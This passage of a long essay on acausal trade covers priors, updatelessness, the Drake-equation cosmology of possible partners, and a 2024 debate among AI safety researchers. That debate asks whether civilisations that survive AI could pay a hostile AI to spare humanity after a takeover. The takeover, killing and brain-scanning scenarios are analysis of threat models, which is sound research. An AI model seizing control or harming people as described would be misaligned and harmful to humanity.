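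The universal prior can give B and Z very different weights, even though "as few staples as possible" takes only slightly longer to write than "as many staples as possible". A's prior gives weight to worlds, and the goals in a world depend on what produced the agents there. If the usual processes often produce agents who want staples and almost never produce agents who hate them, B will outweigh Z by a wide margin. Müller does prove a symmetry for strings. If a set of computers on which the random walk settles also contains, for every computer, another that swaps all the zeros and ones in its output, then each string has the same probability as its mirror image. But that result doesn't guarantee equal weights for agents with opposite goals.

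Many demands aren't opposed in this way. Armstrong calls two sets of values opposed if each agent would rather its trading partner did nothing than worked towards any mixture of the two. An agent that wants more green things is opposed to one that wants fewer, but not to one that wants blue things, since those two only compete for material and can both benefit from a deal. Armstrong notes that opposed agents may be offered nothing in trade except that others will refrain from working against them.

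True opposites can still block a deal among everyone else. Demski's *Geometric UDT* treats the choice of policy as a bargain among hypotheses about values, and picks the policy that maximises the product of their gains. If two parties have exactly opposite values, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the best they can jointly do is gain nothing. The product is then zero whatever the policy does for the others, and the method can't distinguish a good deal for them from no deal. If every set of values has its opposite among the parties, any policy that is better for one party is worse for another. Demski suggests that a policy may have to satisfy only a "winning coalition", so someone has to decide whom to leave out.

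Leike and Hutter reach a similar result for environments. For any policy, they can construct a "buddy environment" that rewards it and punishes a rival policy. No policy therefore beats another in every environment, and an agent has to use the prior's weights to rank them.

### One goal for everybody

If A should deal with every possible agent, it doesn't have to negotiate with them one at a time. Suppose they all agree to use their material wherever it does the most good, counting each agent's values in proportion to its weight. Every one of them would then be maximising the same quantity:

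U = Σ w(i) × U(i)

Here U(i) measures how well things go by the values of agent i, w(i) is that agent's weight in the prior, and the sum covers all possible agents. This is the single compromise that Dai proposed in 2009.

Suppose any agent can turn the material for 10 paperclips into 50 staples. Under the joint function, it should do so if the weight on staples is more than one fifth of the weight on paperclips. If the weights come from program length, it should make staples when the staple-lovers take two more bits to describe than the paperclip-lovers, and paperclips when they take three more. This holds for every agent in every world, so A would make exactly what B would have made with the same material, and A's fondness for paperclips would have no special influence on its choice.

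The scale on which each agent's values enter the sum matters as much as the weights. Counting each staple as two units instead of one has the same effect as making the staple-lovers one bit simpler to describe. Utility functions have no natural common unit, so someone has to choose the scale too. Armstrong avoids this problem in his own model of trade by assuming that a fair deal gives both parties equal gains on whatever scales they have.

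Armstrong sees the joint function as a reason against deals with all possible agents, though he allows that such deals remain an option. In *Acausal trade* he objects that such a deal brings an existing agent no profit. He also asks how agents could come to share the prior that the function requires, and how much effort they would need to avoid deals with logically impossible agents. The lack of a shared prior is especially serious for a joint function. Two agents with slightly different priors can still strike a bargain if the return is high enough, but if their priors lead them to maximise different sums, they are no longer pursuing one goal.

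### How much to forget

A doesn't have to go all the way back to a prior over every computable world. It could ignore only the result of the coin toss and keep the rest of its knowledge. Who counts as a partner depends on how much it ignores:

| What A leaves out of account | Whom it can trade with | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agents that may exist | Evidence |
| The coin toss | B as well | The odds of the toss |
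| All its observations | Agents in any computable world | The choice of machine |
| Its mathematics too | Agents in impossible worlds as well | A prior over false mathematics |

Nesov thinks updateless decision theory makes an agent forget too much. In the theory's pure form, an agent chooses its policy from a position of maximal ignorance, where it can't work out the best policy or even write it down, and may not have a clear idea of what it wants. In practice, an agent has to choose how much to forget. Nesov describes this as choosing whose decision to follow, since an agent that has forgotten something is in effect a different, more ignorant agent. Being updateless then becomes a kind of acausal trade, in which the agent first has to pick a partner from among its more ignorant selves.

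This describes the problem well, but it leaves A's reasoning circular. A already knows that B doesn't exist when it chooses an adviser, so if it chooses by its current interests, it will pick one who knows that too, rather than the ignorant one.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski 2024) illustrates the danger of going back to too early a prior. In its example, the prior gives half its weight to Earth and half to Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to behave like updating agents. On Earth, Omega offers the usual counterfactual mugging. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 there, so if the lizards offer more than that for refusing, an updateless agent refuses. It still refuses after years on Earth without meeting a lizard, because nothing it sees reduces the weight it gives Lizard World. A broad prior contains countless worlds like this.

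Dai replied in the comments that updating agents can have the same problem. Someone with a high prior for a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples will never eat an apple. Dai thought that a reasonable prior would give such gods little weight. Demski answered that evidence can at least lower an updating agent's belief in the god, while an updateless agent can't revise its first estimate of the lizards. That seems right, so an updateless agent needs a better prior than an updating one, even though it has less information with which to choose it.

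### Changing the prior later

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed that an agent should be able to correct its prior without updating on everything it learns. The proposal concerns agents that commit to a policy early and later think of a possibility they had missed. Instead of ignoring the new possibility, as a closed-minded agent would, an open-minded agent works out what weight it should have given that possibility at the start and switches to the policy that would have been best under the corrected prior.

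Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces someone who predicts her policy and moves first. Alice loses 1 if she swerves, 10 if they crash, and nothing if she goes straight and the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves for someone who will never swerve, so she plans to go straight. Then the predictor goes straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and go straight whatever she does. If x is the weight she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, she loses 10 × x on average by going straight and 1 by swerving, so she should swerve if x is more than one tenth.

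A normal predictor can exploit this by going straight on purpose, so that Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues describe a version of the theory that avoids this exploitation by sticking to the old policy in these cases. But they prefer to accept some exploitation, because the old policy is a mistake under Alice's corrected prior.

Open-mindedness doesn't let A exclude B as a possible partner, though. Alice corrects her prior because she has thought of something new, and learning how a coin landed doesn't reveal a new possibility. If A had never thought of staple agents, becoming open-minded would add one to its list of possible partners, at whatever weight B should have had all along. Open-mindedness might also give people who want staples a reason to describe staple agents to A in detail.

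Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set the corrected weights. They mention giving every possibility equal weight, or thinking about the evolutionary processes that might have produced the other player. The two methods could give A different answers about B, and the difference could determine whether A and B trade.

Demski goes further and considers an agent that eventually takes every fact into account, though perhaps long after learning it. Suppose Omega returns every week, always asking for $100 because of the same lost coin toss. An ordinary updateless agent pays forever, but one with Demski's "eventual learning" pays for a while and then stops. By the same rule, A would make staples for a time and then give up on B, so in the long run only partners who may exist would count. Demski doesn't firmly endorse the rule, which doesn't specify how long the delay lasts.

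Bargaining would produce a different kind of limit. In Demski's example, Omega comes five times about the same coin, the agent starts with $500, and bargaining between the two possible outcomes maximises the product of what the agent ends up with in each. Paying twice gives the highest product, leaving $20,500 in the lucky world and $300 in the unlucky one. Paying every time would leave nothing in the unlucky world. So the weight that A gives to B's world could depend on how much A is asked to give up for it, and the weights wouldn't always be equal even if the coin were fair. Demski admits that the unlucky world gains nothing from this bargain alone, and would need to get something from a larger one.

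None of these methods determines which prior is correct, which Demski thinks is a real question. If people building an AI had narrowed their own prior to two candidates, they would want the AI to find out which was right rather than fix a policy using an average of the two. Demski argues that people are in the same position with respect to themselves, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. Dai also doubted that priors are purely subjective and saw the question as one that philosophy has yet to settle. If they are right, A and B might have arrived at the same prior by thinking long enough. But if priors are partly a matter of what an agent cares about, as on the caring measure that Dai leaned towards in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, more thinking may not bring their priors any closer.

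### Contracts in the prior

A participant in a 2026 discussion of acausal trade suggested a way for agents to cooperate without settling on a whole prior. Two agents would each give some control over their behaviour to a contract, a small computation much like Nesov's adjudicator. Laws and moral principles similarly govern a narrow part of what many different people do. Agents who can't communicate might find the same contracts by searching their priors over programs, just as separately trained neural networks might find the same useful circuits in their data. They would give influence to many contracts at once, and each contract would compute general principles for all the situations in which some agent might be following it.

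This would spare A from imagining B in detail, since the contract needs only a rough estimate of how many agents would follow it and what they could do for each other. Another participant asked how anyone could tell that a huge, messy agent would really do what the contract required. The reply was that an agent should leave this judgement to the contract, which can evaluate the whole class of such agents in advance. But that doesn't help A decide whether to give the contract any control.

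Contracts also have to be short for strangers to find them, and the choice of machine matters most for short programs. Müller points out that a fixed constant can matter a great deal for short strings, though it makes little difference to long ones. A difference of 30 bits would hardly change the relative complexity of two billion-bit programs, but among contracts of 20 to 50 bits, it could move one from the top of A's list to the bottom of B's.

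## Would civilisations that survive AI pay to rescue those that did not?

Whether A trades with B depends on how much weight A gives B's world. A and B are hypothetical, but in 2024 several AI safety researchers argued over the same choice of weight in a deal that some of them would like humanity to make. An AI that takes over the world might kill everyone in it, and the researchers asked whether people in worlds where AI went well could offer it something in return for letting humans live.

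### The rescue proposal

David Matolcsi made the proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who suggested on the SL4 message board in 2007 that a hostile AI might spare people if it thought it could be in a simulation. Matolcsi was also answering Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued in 2022 that good decision theory wouldn't make an AI generous, so somebody would have to give it something in return for sparing people.

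Matolcsi thinks a civilisation that survives AI might give up some of its resources to rescue those that did not. Humans in some other world might succeed at alignment, meaning that they build a powerful AI with aims they endorse, and go on to control many galaxies. They could then set aside some planets for AIs that took over but left their makers alive and free on Earth. Matolcsi suggests ten planets for each one spared. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would then lose one planet in the world it controls and gain ten in a world that humans control.

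He mostly describes the surviving civilisations as simulating young AIs and rewarding the ones that behave well. That would make this another case where an agent gives something up because it may be simulated. But he considers the plan basically the same as acausal trade, and several commenters thought it would work without simulations if each side could predict the other.

Both sides can gain because they value planets differently. One planet is as good as another to the AI, but most people would mind losing Earth and everyone on it far more than having slightly fewer galaxies. Matolcsi concedes that the trade is a bad deal for anyone who values all planets equally, because they would give up ten planets to save one.

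Sparing humanity may mean giving up much more than a planet. An AI in a hurry might want to turn all of Earth into factories, and leaving people alive would slow it down. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Allowing for rival aliens who might reach some galaxies first, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the reachable universe.

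### Seventy-five coin tosses

In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Soares objected that the branches of a quantum universe where people succeed would be too rare for the winners to offer an AI much. An AI that cares about all the branches will value a payment in proportion to the weight of the branches where it arrives. Each even-odds quantum event that has to go people's way halves that weight. If people were 75 such events away from success, the successful branches would have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight, or about one part in 38 billion trillion. The winners could then give up all of the roughly 10²² stars within reach, and the AI would value the payment at about a quarter of a star.

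Soares chose 75 because it is roughly the point where the winners no longer have enough to trade for a star, and said it wasn't an estimate of how unlikely success is. His best guess was that the true weight is even lower if people fail, but he hadn't thought about this in detail and expected that arguments could change his mind.

A 20% chance that humanity succeeds doesn't mean that 20% of branches succeed. Suppose you think alignment is equally likely to be easy enough for a civilisation like ours to solve despite its mistakes, or far too hard for us. Nearly every branch succeeds in the first case and nearly every branch fails in the second, so your chance of success is 50% even though you don't expect half the branches to succeed in either case. If an AI has taken over, alignment was probably too hard, in which case hardly any branches contain people who could pay for a rescue.

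Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought Soares couldn't believe in such tiny odds and still think his own work worthwhile. Suppose that his work lowers the risk of disaster by one in ten billion. He was born instead of a sibling because of a little luck at conception, so a little luck could also have produced someone else just as useful. Luck over the past few decades could therefore change the odds by at least one in ten billion. Even over ten years, a change in the weather might spare him a week's illness, which by the same reasoning would change the odds by about one in ten trillion. Both figures are far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. If these figures were wrong, Matolcsi said, Soares would do more good by fighting malaria.

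Soares agreed that 75 accidents could change a great deal over 50 years by changing who is born. He thought 2⁻⁷⁵ was more plausible for branches that split off in the last few years before a takeover. The argument from his own usefulness gives the trade little support in any case, because Greenblatt admitted that the winners would struggle to pay if only one branch in ten billion survived.

Including branches that split from ours earlier adds more surviving civilisations, but Soares pointed out that those civilisations would also have more doomed populations to care about and less reason to favour ours. Matolcsi replied that only the ratio of successes to failures matters, because a larger set of branches contains more of both.

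### Insurance bought young

Greenblatt didn't think the surviving civilisations had to be human. If evolved species keep control of 1% of everything and spend a millionth of it on rescues, AIs can expect one part in 100 million of a universe in return for sparing their makers. Soares accepted this way of calculating. If the survivors control 1/X of reality and spend 1/Y of their resources on rescues, the offer is worth 1/(X × Y) of a universe, and an AI gains by accepting it if sparing its makers takes less than that. But he doubted that anyone would spend so much on strangers.

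Greenblatt answered that surviving civilisations might do it as insurance. If species on three planets each have an independent one-half chance of losing control to their AI, each species alone has a one-half chance of dying out. But if they agree that any survivors will spend up to a thousandth of their resources on paying the other planets' AIs to spare the species there, everyone lives unless all three species lose control, which has a one-in-eight chance of happening.

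Soares thought the more competent species would drop out as soon as they had examined their own prospects, just as people don't share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. The smoker can argue that the others would have wanted him in the pool before anyone checked for tumours, but they can reply that they don't smoke.

Greenblatt replied that the smoker should have joined at the age of ten, before he started. If each species could work out, by thinking hard enough, whether its risk is 99.99999% or 0.0000001%, each would expect to do better by making the deal before it found out. Greenblatt compared this to a counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi, where a species that turns out to be safe is in the position of the person Omega asks for $100.

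Soares accepts such payments in principle. He expects competent civilisations to look for points where their own history could have gone wrong and to pay for the people there, because they don't treat their own branch as the only one that counts. But he thinks they could find better customers than us. For instance, a civilisation might have had a few rebels with a small chance of launching an AI too early. The civilisation could work out fairly exactly what that AI would have wanted, and it would be rescuing its own people. He also distrusts a policy that is valid only if customers ignore how competent they are.

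Greenblatt answered that the pool could consist only of species that looked as likely to fail as ours. Greenblatt understood Soares to estimate our risk of failure at about 85%. Each member would then have a 15% chance of being one of those who pay, so nobody would be tricking a more competent partner. Greenblatt expected more than 0.1% of the members to survive even in the worst tenth of cases, and thought that would be enough to rescue the rest.

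Soares still worried that the members would all fail together. If the difficulty of alignment decides the fate of all three planets at once, their agreement saves nobody within any one world. Half the time all three species survive without needing rescue, and otherwise none is left to pay for one, so each species still has a one-half chance of dying out.

### What the winners would have to pay

Let s be the weight of the worlds where people succeed, y the share of their resources that the winners give to the AI, and c the share that the AI gives up by sparing its makers. If all the worlds are the same size, the AI values resources equally wherever they are, and each side pays only if the other would, then the AI gains when

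s × y > (1 − s) × c

This is the same condition as the one for trade between A and B, written with different letters. The table shows the least the winners would have to give up, counting a star as one part in 10²² of a universe and a year's delay as one part in 100 million.

| Weight of the winners' worlds | Payment for sparing one star | Payment for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, the chance as judged in advance | About 6 stars | One part in 18 million of their universe |
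| 0.1%, Greenblatt's lower limit | About 1,000 stars | One part in 100,000 |
| One in ten billion | 10 billion stars | 100 universes |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | About 4 universes | About 380 trillion universes |

If the chance of surviving AI is 15%, surviving civilisations could trade for a year's delay while giving up very little. If it is one in ten billion, they could still trade for a star but not for a year's delay, and at 2⁻⁷⁵ they could trade for neither.

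The numbers at the top and bottom can both be right. The best estimate in advance may have been a 15% chance of success, and alignment may turn out to be so hard that only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches succeed. An updating AI that has worked this out will use the lower number, or zero if there is only one world. An updateless AI whose prior matches the earlier estimate will use 15%.

### Partners who exist only ex ante

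James Faville, a researcher who has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, defended the higher number in a comment that included a section titled "Trading with nonexistent agents is normal". Faville noted that people today can't carry out the trade because they can neither examine nor rescue distant aliens. The trader on our side would be the AI that a successful humanity builds. So others have to decide whether to deal with an AI that, on the figures in the dispute, has an 85% chance of never existing.

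According to Faville, insurance buyers have a reason to prefer partners who actually exist. They want to avoid disaster in whichever world comes about, and a deal that is excellent on average may leave them with nothing when they need help. But an agent with "increasing utility in resources" should readily trade with a partner that had some chance of existing under a less informed prior. Insurance buyers also prefer more resources to fewer, so Faville presumably means agents for whom extra resources don't lose much of their value.

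Suppose two partners ask an agent for the same favour. One certainly exists and offers 2 units in return. The other has a 50% prior probability of existing and offers 10. An agent that values every unit equally should prefer the uncertain partner, whose offer is worth 5 units on average. An agent that needs 2 units to stay alive and has little use for more should take the certain 2.

Faville sees two advantages in accepting partners who turn out not to exist. An agent with more partners to choose from can be pickier, and some of the absent ones may offer very good terms because they are desperate to stay above some minimum, as humans who want to survive are. An AI that just wants as many paperclips as possible can insure them, since it doesn't mind a loss in one world if it gains more in another. But the agent may turn out to have given up resources for nothing, so the terms have to make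 up for that, as Omega's $10,000 does. Faville expects they often would.

Risk-averse agents could also take part indirectly. Faville suggests they might first make trades that increase their resources on average and then trade the gains for firmer guarantees.

Suppose again that the three planets succeed or fail together, and that each of these two possible worlds has half the weight. In the world where they all fail, no survivor exists to pay the AIs. But an updateless AI there can still count payments from the survivors in the world where all three succeed. Correlated failure therefore rules out the deal only for an AI that needs its partners to exist.

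The surviving civilisations also have to be updateless. If they learn that alignment was easy, they also learn that hardly anyone in their position needed rescuing, and they would be making paperclips for AIs that never took over. Greenblatt's final version requires less of the AI, because some civilisations survive even in bad cases and can give it resources, but species that learn they are safe must still hand over resources as if they didn't know.

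Some of these partners may be logically impossible. The difficulty of alignment depends partly on mathematics, so if it was always too hard for a civilisation with our history, no consistent world contains a version of us that succeeded. Faville proposes that traders consider the physical facts about a civilisation, up to about the present, but ignore some of the logical facts that determine what sort of AI it builds, which Faville compares to a digit of pi. Soares had said that competence is too closely tied to reasoning to ignore, but Faville replied that this is true of the species and needn't be true of the AI it builds.

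Matolcsi had assumed that acausal trade needs a multiverse. A commenter said that an updateless agent with a reasonable prior could do without one, and Matolcsi deferred to them and accepted that the other worlds needn't exist. That is correct for such an agent, but nobody in the exchange showed that an AI that had seized a planet would be one. Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that it would follow something like causal decision theory, and Faville wasn't sure how many AIs from Earth would end up updateless. Faville still guessed that if humanity lost control and had no way to survive that took fewer resources, it would have a 30% chance of surviving to a substantial extent through some kind of insurance trade.

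### Would the winners keep their side?

Matolcsi wanted to commit now, because he expected to feel less strongly about the deal after a million safe years. A commenter replied that nothing Matolcsi does today can bind his future self, and compared him to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour a promise to spend one part in 100 million of a fortune on action figures. The commenter answered that small fractions matter less to us than they will to people who value every additional galaxy as much as the last.

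After the discussion, Matolcsi settled for a weaker promise. If he lives to see a good outcome and finds no serious new objection, he will argue for the payments and contribute to them himself. He was cautious partly because a firm commitment to acausal deals might expose people to blackmail.

Soares doubted that civilisations that survive AI would want to pay even if they could, because he thinks one large universe is probably worth more than two of half the size. Matolcsi found this hard to reconcile with warnings that AI will kill people's children. He said that anyone who wouldn't give up a billionth of the future to save the children should admit to caring mainly about the size of the future.

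### Which AI should they pay?

Even surviving civilisations that were willing to trade would have to know what to offer the hostile AI. Soares pointed out that not every such AI wants paperclips. Some may want giant gold obelisks, and the survivors can't easily find out which kind of AI killed people elsewhere.

Matolcsi answered that the winners could choose at random which kind of AI to compensate. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds, and the winners in each branch choose only one. Paperclip AIs control a hundredth of the losing worlds and receive compensation in a hundredth of the winning ones. They give up less and receive less in the same proportion, so the trade is as good for them as if they were the only kind.

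This works only if the winners choose each kind of AI about as often as it occurs. Soares compared their task to reconstructing a gas that started in the corner of a box and has been bouncing around for billions of years. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of particles, but very hard to describe one that would run back into the corner. The winners might likewise spread their payments over huge numbers of plausible AIs that hardly ever occur. Each unnecessary doubling of the list halves the payment a real AI can expect. Soares thought the list might be 50 or even 1,000 doublings too long, and 75 would divide the expected payment by 2⁷⁵.

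Matolcsi replied that an AI might be equally unable to tell which kinds really occur. Soares withdrew the objection after Matolcsi proposed a bet and the two discussed its terms in private. Winners who wanted a realistic sample could watch for real species in their own region that were about to launch hostile AIs. Even if their list was much too long, AIs that couldn't tell whether they were on the real part of it would gain on average by accepting. Soares still thought it would be hard to keep a superintelligent AI from telling the difference.

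### What existing partners would still dispute

Several of these disagreements would remain if everyone knew that the winners existed.

| Disagreement | What it concerns | Could it arise between partners who both exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to count winners who were likely in advance but never existed | Existence | No |
| Whether similar species all fail together | Correlated failure | Yes, if too few winners are left to pay |
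| Whether the winners can tell which AIs to pay | Finding the partner | Yes |
| Whether sparing people costs a planet or years of delay | Price | Yes |
| Whether the winners have better uses for their resources | Price | Yes |
| Whether somebody else offers the AI more | Price | Yes |

Sparing people would probably set the AI back most during the takeover, when killing them may help it win. One commenter noted that a young AI may not yet be able to predict what distant surviving civilisations would do. Those civilisations would know this, so what they give the AI might not depend on how it behaves at that stage.

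Another commenter stressed that trade doesn't increase humanity's total share of resources. It lets people in worlds where they succeed use some of their resources to help people in worlds where they fail. If success is very unlikely under every relevant way of weighting the worlds, they have little to spend.

Soares suggested that surviving civilisations might instead recreate the people who died and give them a home, which would save giving the AI something in return for keeping them alive. This would help copies in the survivors' own world, but it would give the AI no reason to spare the originals.

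Soares expects other bidders to matter more than the insurance pool. An AI that kills everyone might first scan their brains, in case it later meets aliens who would pay for the scans. Some aliens might buy them out of kindness, though others might have uses for human minds that humans would hate. Such a sale needs no updateless reasoning, because the buyer exists and can pay the AI directly.

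## How much is left if the universe is small and nearly empty?

Aliens can buy brain scans only if they exist. Most arguments for acausal cooperation also assume that reality is big enough to hold a great many agents. Suppose instead that space is finite, every quantum event has a single result, and few or no civilisations besides ours ever arise. How much an agent loses then depends on whether it is sure of all this and whether it is an updating agent.

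### Where the partners come from

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) makes the fullest case for cooperating with distant strangers. It starts from a game of Hofstadter's in which twenty people who can't communicate each choose between adding $2 to everyone else's winnings and adding $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone keeps. For someone who treats their own choice as evidence about the others', giving is better if it makes each of the other 19 at least 14 percentage points more likely to give. With 1,000 other players, a quarter of a percentage point would be enough.

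Strangers on other planets probably don't think much like us, so any link between us and one of them is weak, and the argument needs many such strangers. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no link with us. If a billion agents do have one, and our cooperating raises each one's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

Any one of several theories, if true, would provide that many agents. Space may be infinite. The universe may expand and collapse repeatedly, with new civilisations each time. Eternal inflation, a theory of the early universe, implies many universes with different physical constants. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics says that the universe has many branches, and modal realism says that every possible world exists. The argument fails only if all of these theories are false.

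Emptiness wouldn't eliminate the partners either, unless the universe were also small. An infinite space with only one civilisation in every billion regions the size of our observable universe would still contain infinitely many civilisations.

### How many partners a weak link needs

In Treutlein's model, the value that an agent expects is

V = own + (n − 1) × Σ p(t) × u(t)

Here "own" is what the agent produces for itself, n is the number of agents, p(t) is the probability it assigns to any other agent being of type t, and u(t) is how much an agent of that type produces for it. The sum covers all types. The agent can ignore the first term when n is huge. If n is 1, only the first term remains, so the agent should make what it wants.

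For cases in between, suppose the paperclip agent has N staple agents and N other paperclip agents as counterparts, and that its choice to cooperate raises each one's probability of cooperating by d. If it makes staples, it gives up 10 paperclips and expects the other paperclip agents to give up another 10 × d × N, but it expects the staple agents to make 50 × d × N paperclips. It expects a net gain if d × N is more than 0.25.

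| How much one agent's choice raises the chance that each other agent cooperates | Agents of each kind needed, besides itself |
|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 1 |
| 10 percentage points | 3 |
| 1 percentage point | 26 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 251 |
| One in a million | 250,001 |

So a small universe doesn't rule out the trade if the few agents in it are closely linked. But agents that think very much alike often want much the same things too, and then they have little to trade. Treutlein has two types of agent that are equally common overall, but each type believes that the others it deals with are more likely to share its own type. When there are many agents, his formulas give these gains over not trading:

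| Belief that another agent is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9.4% |

When there are few agents, it is also harder to dismiss the worry that one's own cooperation might make others less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld points out that three agents can't all be perfect opposites of one another, because if A does the reverse of B, and B the reverse of C, then A does the same as C. In a large population, positive links between agents' choices can therefore add up to far more than negative ones can. With only two agents, the mathematics doesn't favour a positive link over a negative one.

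### Agents that nobody expects

Armstrong adds that agents with no causal contact know nothing about each other individually. At most, they have statistical estimates of how often life arises and what it tends to want. An unusual agent therefore can't expect much from trade, because it can't tell potential partners that it exists. This difficulty would be worst in a sparse universe.

An agent's own existence doesn't help it much. Suppose its kind is either extremely rare or fairly common, with the first much more likely at the outset. The agent can take its own existence as evidence that its kind is common. Agents of other kinds don't have this evidence, so most of its partners will be of its own kind, and they have the least to offer it.

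Unusual agents also have less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines that humanity is about to put one person's values in charge of everything, and that this person happens to make decisions in a way unrelated to how other people decide. Distant agents don't know this person exists, so they will treat humanity the same way whatever the person does, and the person can safely defect. Humanity can't plan to exploit this, because distant agents could expect it if humanity were likely to choose such a person.

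If life is very rare, every civilisation may be unusual, and each would think the others unlikely and offer them little. Armstrong thinks acausal trade could disappear if agents differed enough from one another, and that it probably takes an enormous number of potential partners to make up for so much guesswork.

### How empty might it be?

People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including how fast stars form, how often life begins on suitable planets and how long civilisations last. Many use a single best guess for each factor and conclude that the galaxy contains many alien civilisations, although nobody has observed one.

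*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading it can be to multiply single estimates. In its simplest example, nine factors could each be anything from 0 to 0.2. If you multiply the middle values, each star has a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is negligible. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, more than a fifth of galaxies are empty, because a few low values are enough to make life extremely rare.

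They then did the same with the real factors:

| Basis of the 2018 estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Factors drawn at random from published guesses | 30% | 10% |
| The three researchers' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, given that nobody has seen aliens | 53% to 99.6% | 39% to 85% |

Most of the uncertainty is about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues think the rate at which it begins could lie anywhere in a range of at least 200 orders of magnitude. Even with the most optimistic published guess for every other factor, they get a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

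The range in the bottom row is so wide because people disagree about how much we can infer from not having seen aliens. Finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars hardly changes the estimate. The highest figures come from assuming that civilisations would have spread across the galaxy by now, so that their absence here is strong evidence that none exist.

For acausal trade, these figures may exaggerate the emptiness. A trading partner could live beyond the observable universe, and Sandberg and colleagues think the nearest civilisation may well be there. The Drake equation also counts only the civilisations that exist at one time. If each lasts a million years, the middle of the researchers' range, about 10,000 times as many would arise over ten billion years. An agent that cares about paperclips in every era could trade with all of them.

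### Sure of being alone

An updating agent that is certain it lives in a small, empty universe has no distant partners. The rescue proposal can no longer rely on a pool of other species, which requires several civilisations to exist, or on the quantum branches in which people succeed. Soares's figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ for those branches was already too small for them to offer much, and in a universe with one history it is zero.

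With no other branches or worlds to hold a partner, the agent can trade only with others in its own small world.

### Unsure of being alone

Few agents could be certain that the universe is small and nearly empty. Oesterheld argues that even someone who gives a large universe only a 50% chance should mostly act as if they lived in it, because their choice is linked to so many more choices there.

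The same reasoning can work with a much lower probability. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks there is a 99% chance that it is alone and a 1% chance that the universe contains a million staple agents and a million other paperclip agents, and that its cooperation would make each of them 1% more likely to cooperate. If it makes staples and is alone, it loses 10 paperclips. If the universe is crowded, it can expect to gain 400,000 paperclips for the 10 it gives up. On average, it gains

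0.01 × 400,000 − 10 = 3,990

The agent should cooperate as long as it thinks the probability that the universe is crowded is greater than 1 in 40,000. Its partners in a crowded universe may be just as unsure about the size of the universe, but they can do the same calculation. The agent is still betting on partners who may exist, so this argument doesn't require updateless reasoning.

Sandberg and colleagues' highest estimate of the chance that we are alone in the observable universe still leaves a 15% chance that somebody else lives there. With the same assumptions, the average number of civilisations is 0.072 per galaxy, or roughly 700 million across the ten billion galaxies that their calculation implies. Nearly all of that average comes from the unlikely cases in which civilisations are common. But a bet on acausal trade depends on the average, so someone who thinks we are probably alone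 can still have reason to cooperate.

But this starts to look like Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly won't arrive. Oesterheld's answer to weak links between agents is that if a billion agents each have a small and mostly independent chance of responding, some almost certainly will. That doesn't help with uncertainty about cosmology, because the universe is the same size for everyone. An agent that cooperates because of a one-in-30,000 chance will almost certainly lose its 10 paperclips, and so will everyone who reasons like it. At Oesterheld's 50%, this is much less of a worry.

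The bet also depends on what the agent values. Oesterheld notes that someone who wants to raise average welfare may have far more influence in a small universe, so they might do better to act as if the universe were small.

If the large universe is infinite, the sum no longer works. Any probability above zero would then be enough to outweigh everything else, but the total number of paperclips might be infinite whatever the agent did. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues consider a way around this in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, which is to compare two acts within a region around you, then in larger and larger regions, and choose the act that does better in every region beyond some size. They admit that this can conflict with the very plausible principle that a world is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

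### A wager that needs no aliens

The wager concerns a different uncertainty, about which decision theory is right. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes hold doses of a life-saving cure. One box has a single dose, and the other has ten if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected you to take that box alone. Taking both boxes saves one more life according to causal decision theory, while taking only the second box saves 8.8 more on average according to evidential decision theory.

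Someone who is 99% confident in the causal theory would normally take both boxes. But suppose other people will face similar choices, and your taking one box makes each of them 1% more likely to do the same. Under the evidential theory, each of these people adds 0.088 lives to what is at stake, while under the causal theory they add nothing. About 1,025 such people bring the evidential total to 99 lives. Weighted by your 1% confidence in the evidential theory, those 99 lives equal the one life at stake under the causal theory, weighted by 99%. With any more people, you should take one box.

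The people the wager depends on could all live on Earth. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth could support 10¹⁶ more human lives. The wager can therefore work in a small universe if humanity lasts long enough, but it fails if we are alone and will soon die out.

However, the people in this example are not trading. They all want to save lives, so each is glad if the others take one box, and nobody has to do anything in return. The wager gives an unsure causal theorist a reason to take linked choices seriously, but a paperclip agent still needs to find agents with other goals who can do something for it.

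It also assumes that people should hedge between decision theories, which MacAskill and colleagues concede is an open question. If you are unsure which theory is right, you may also be unsure which rule to use for hedging, then how to choose between those rules, and so on without end.

### When learning changes no weights

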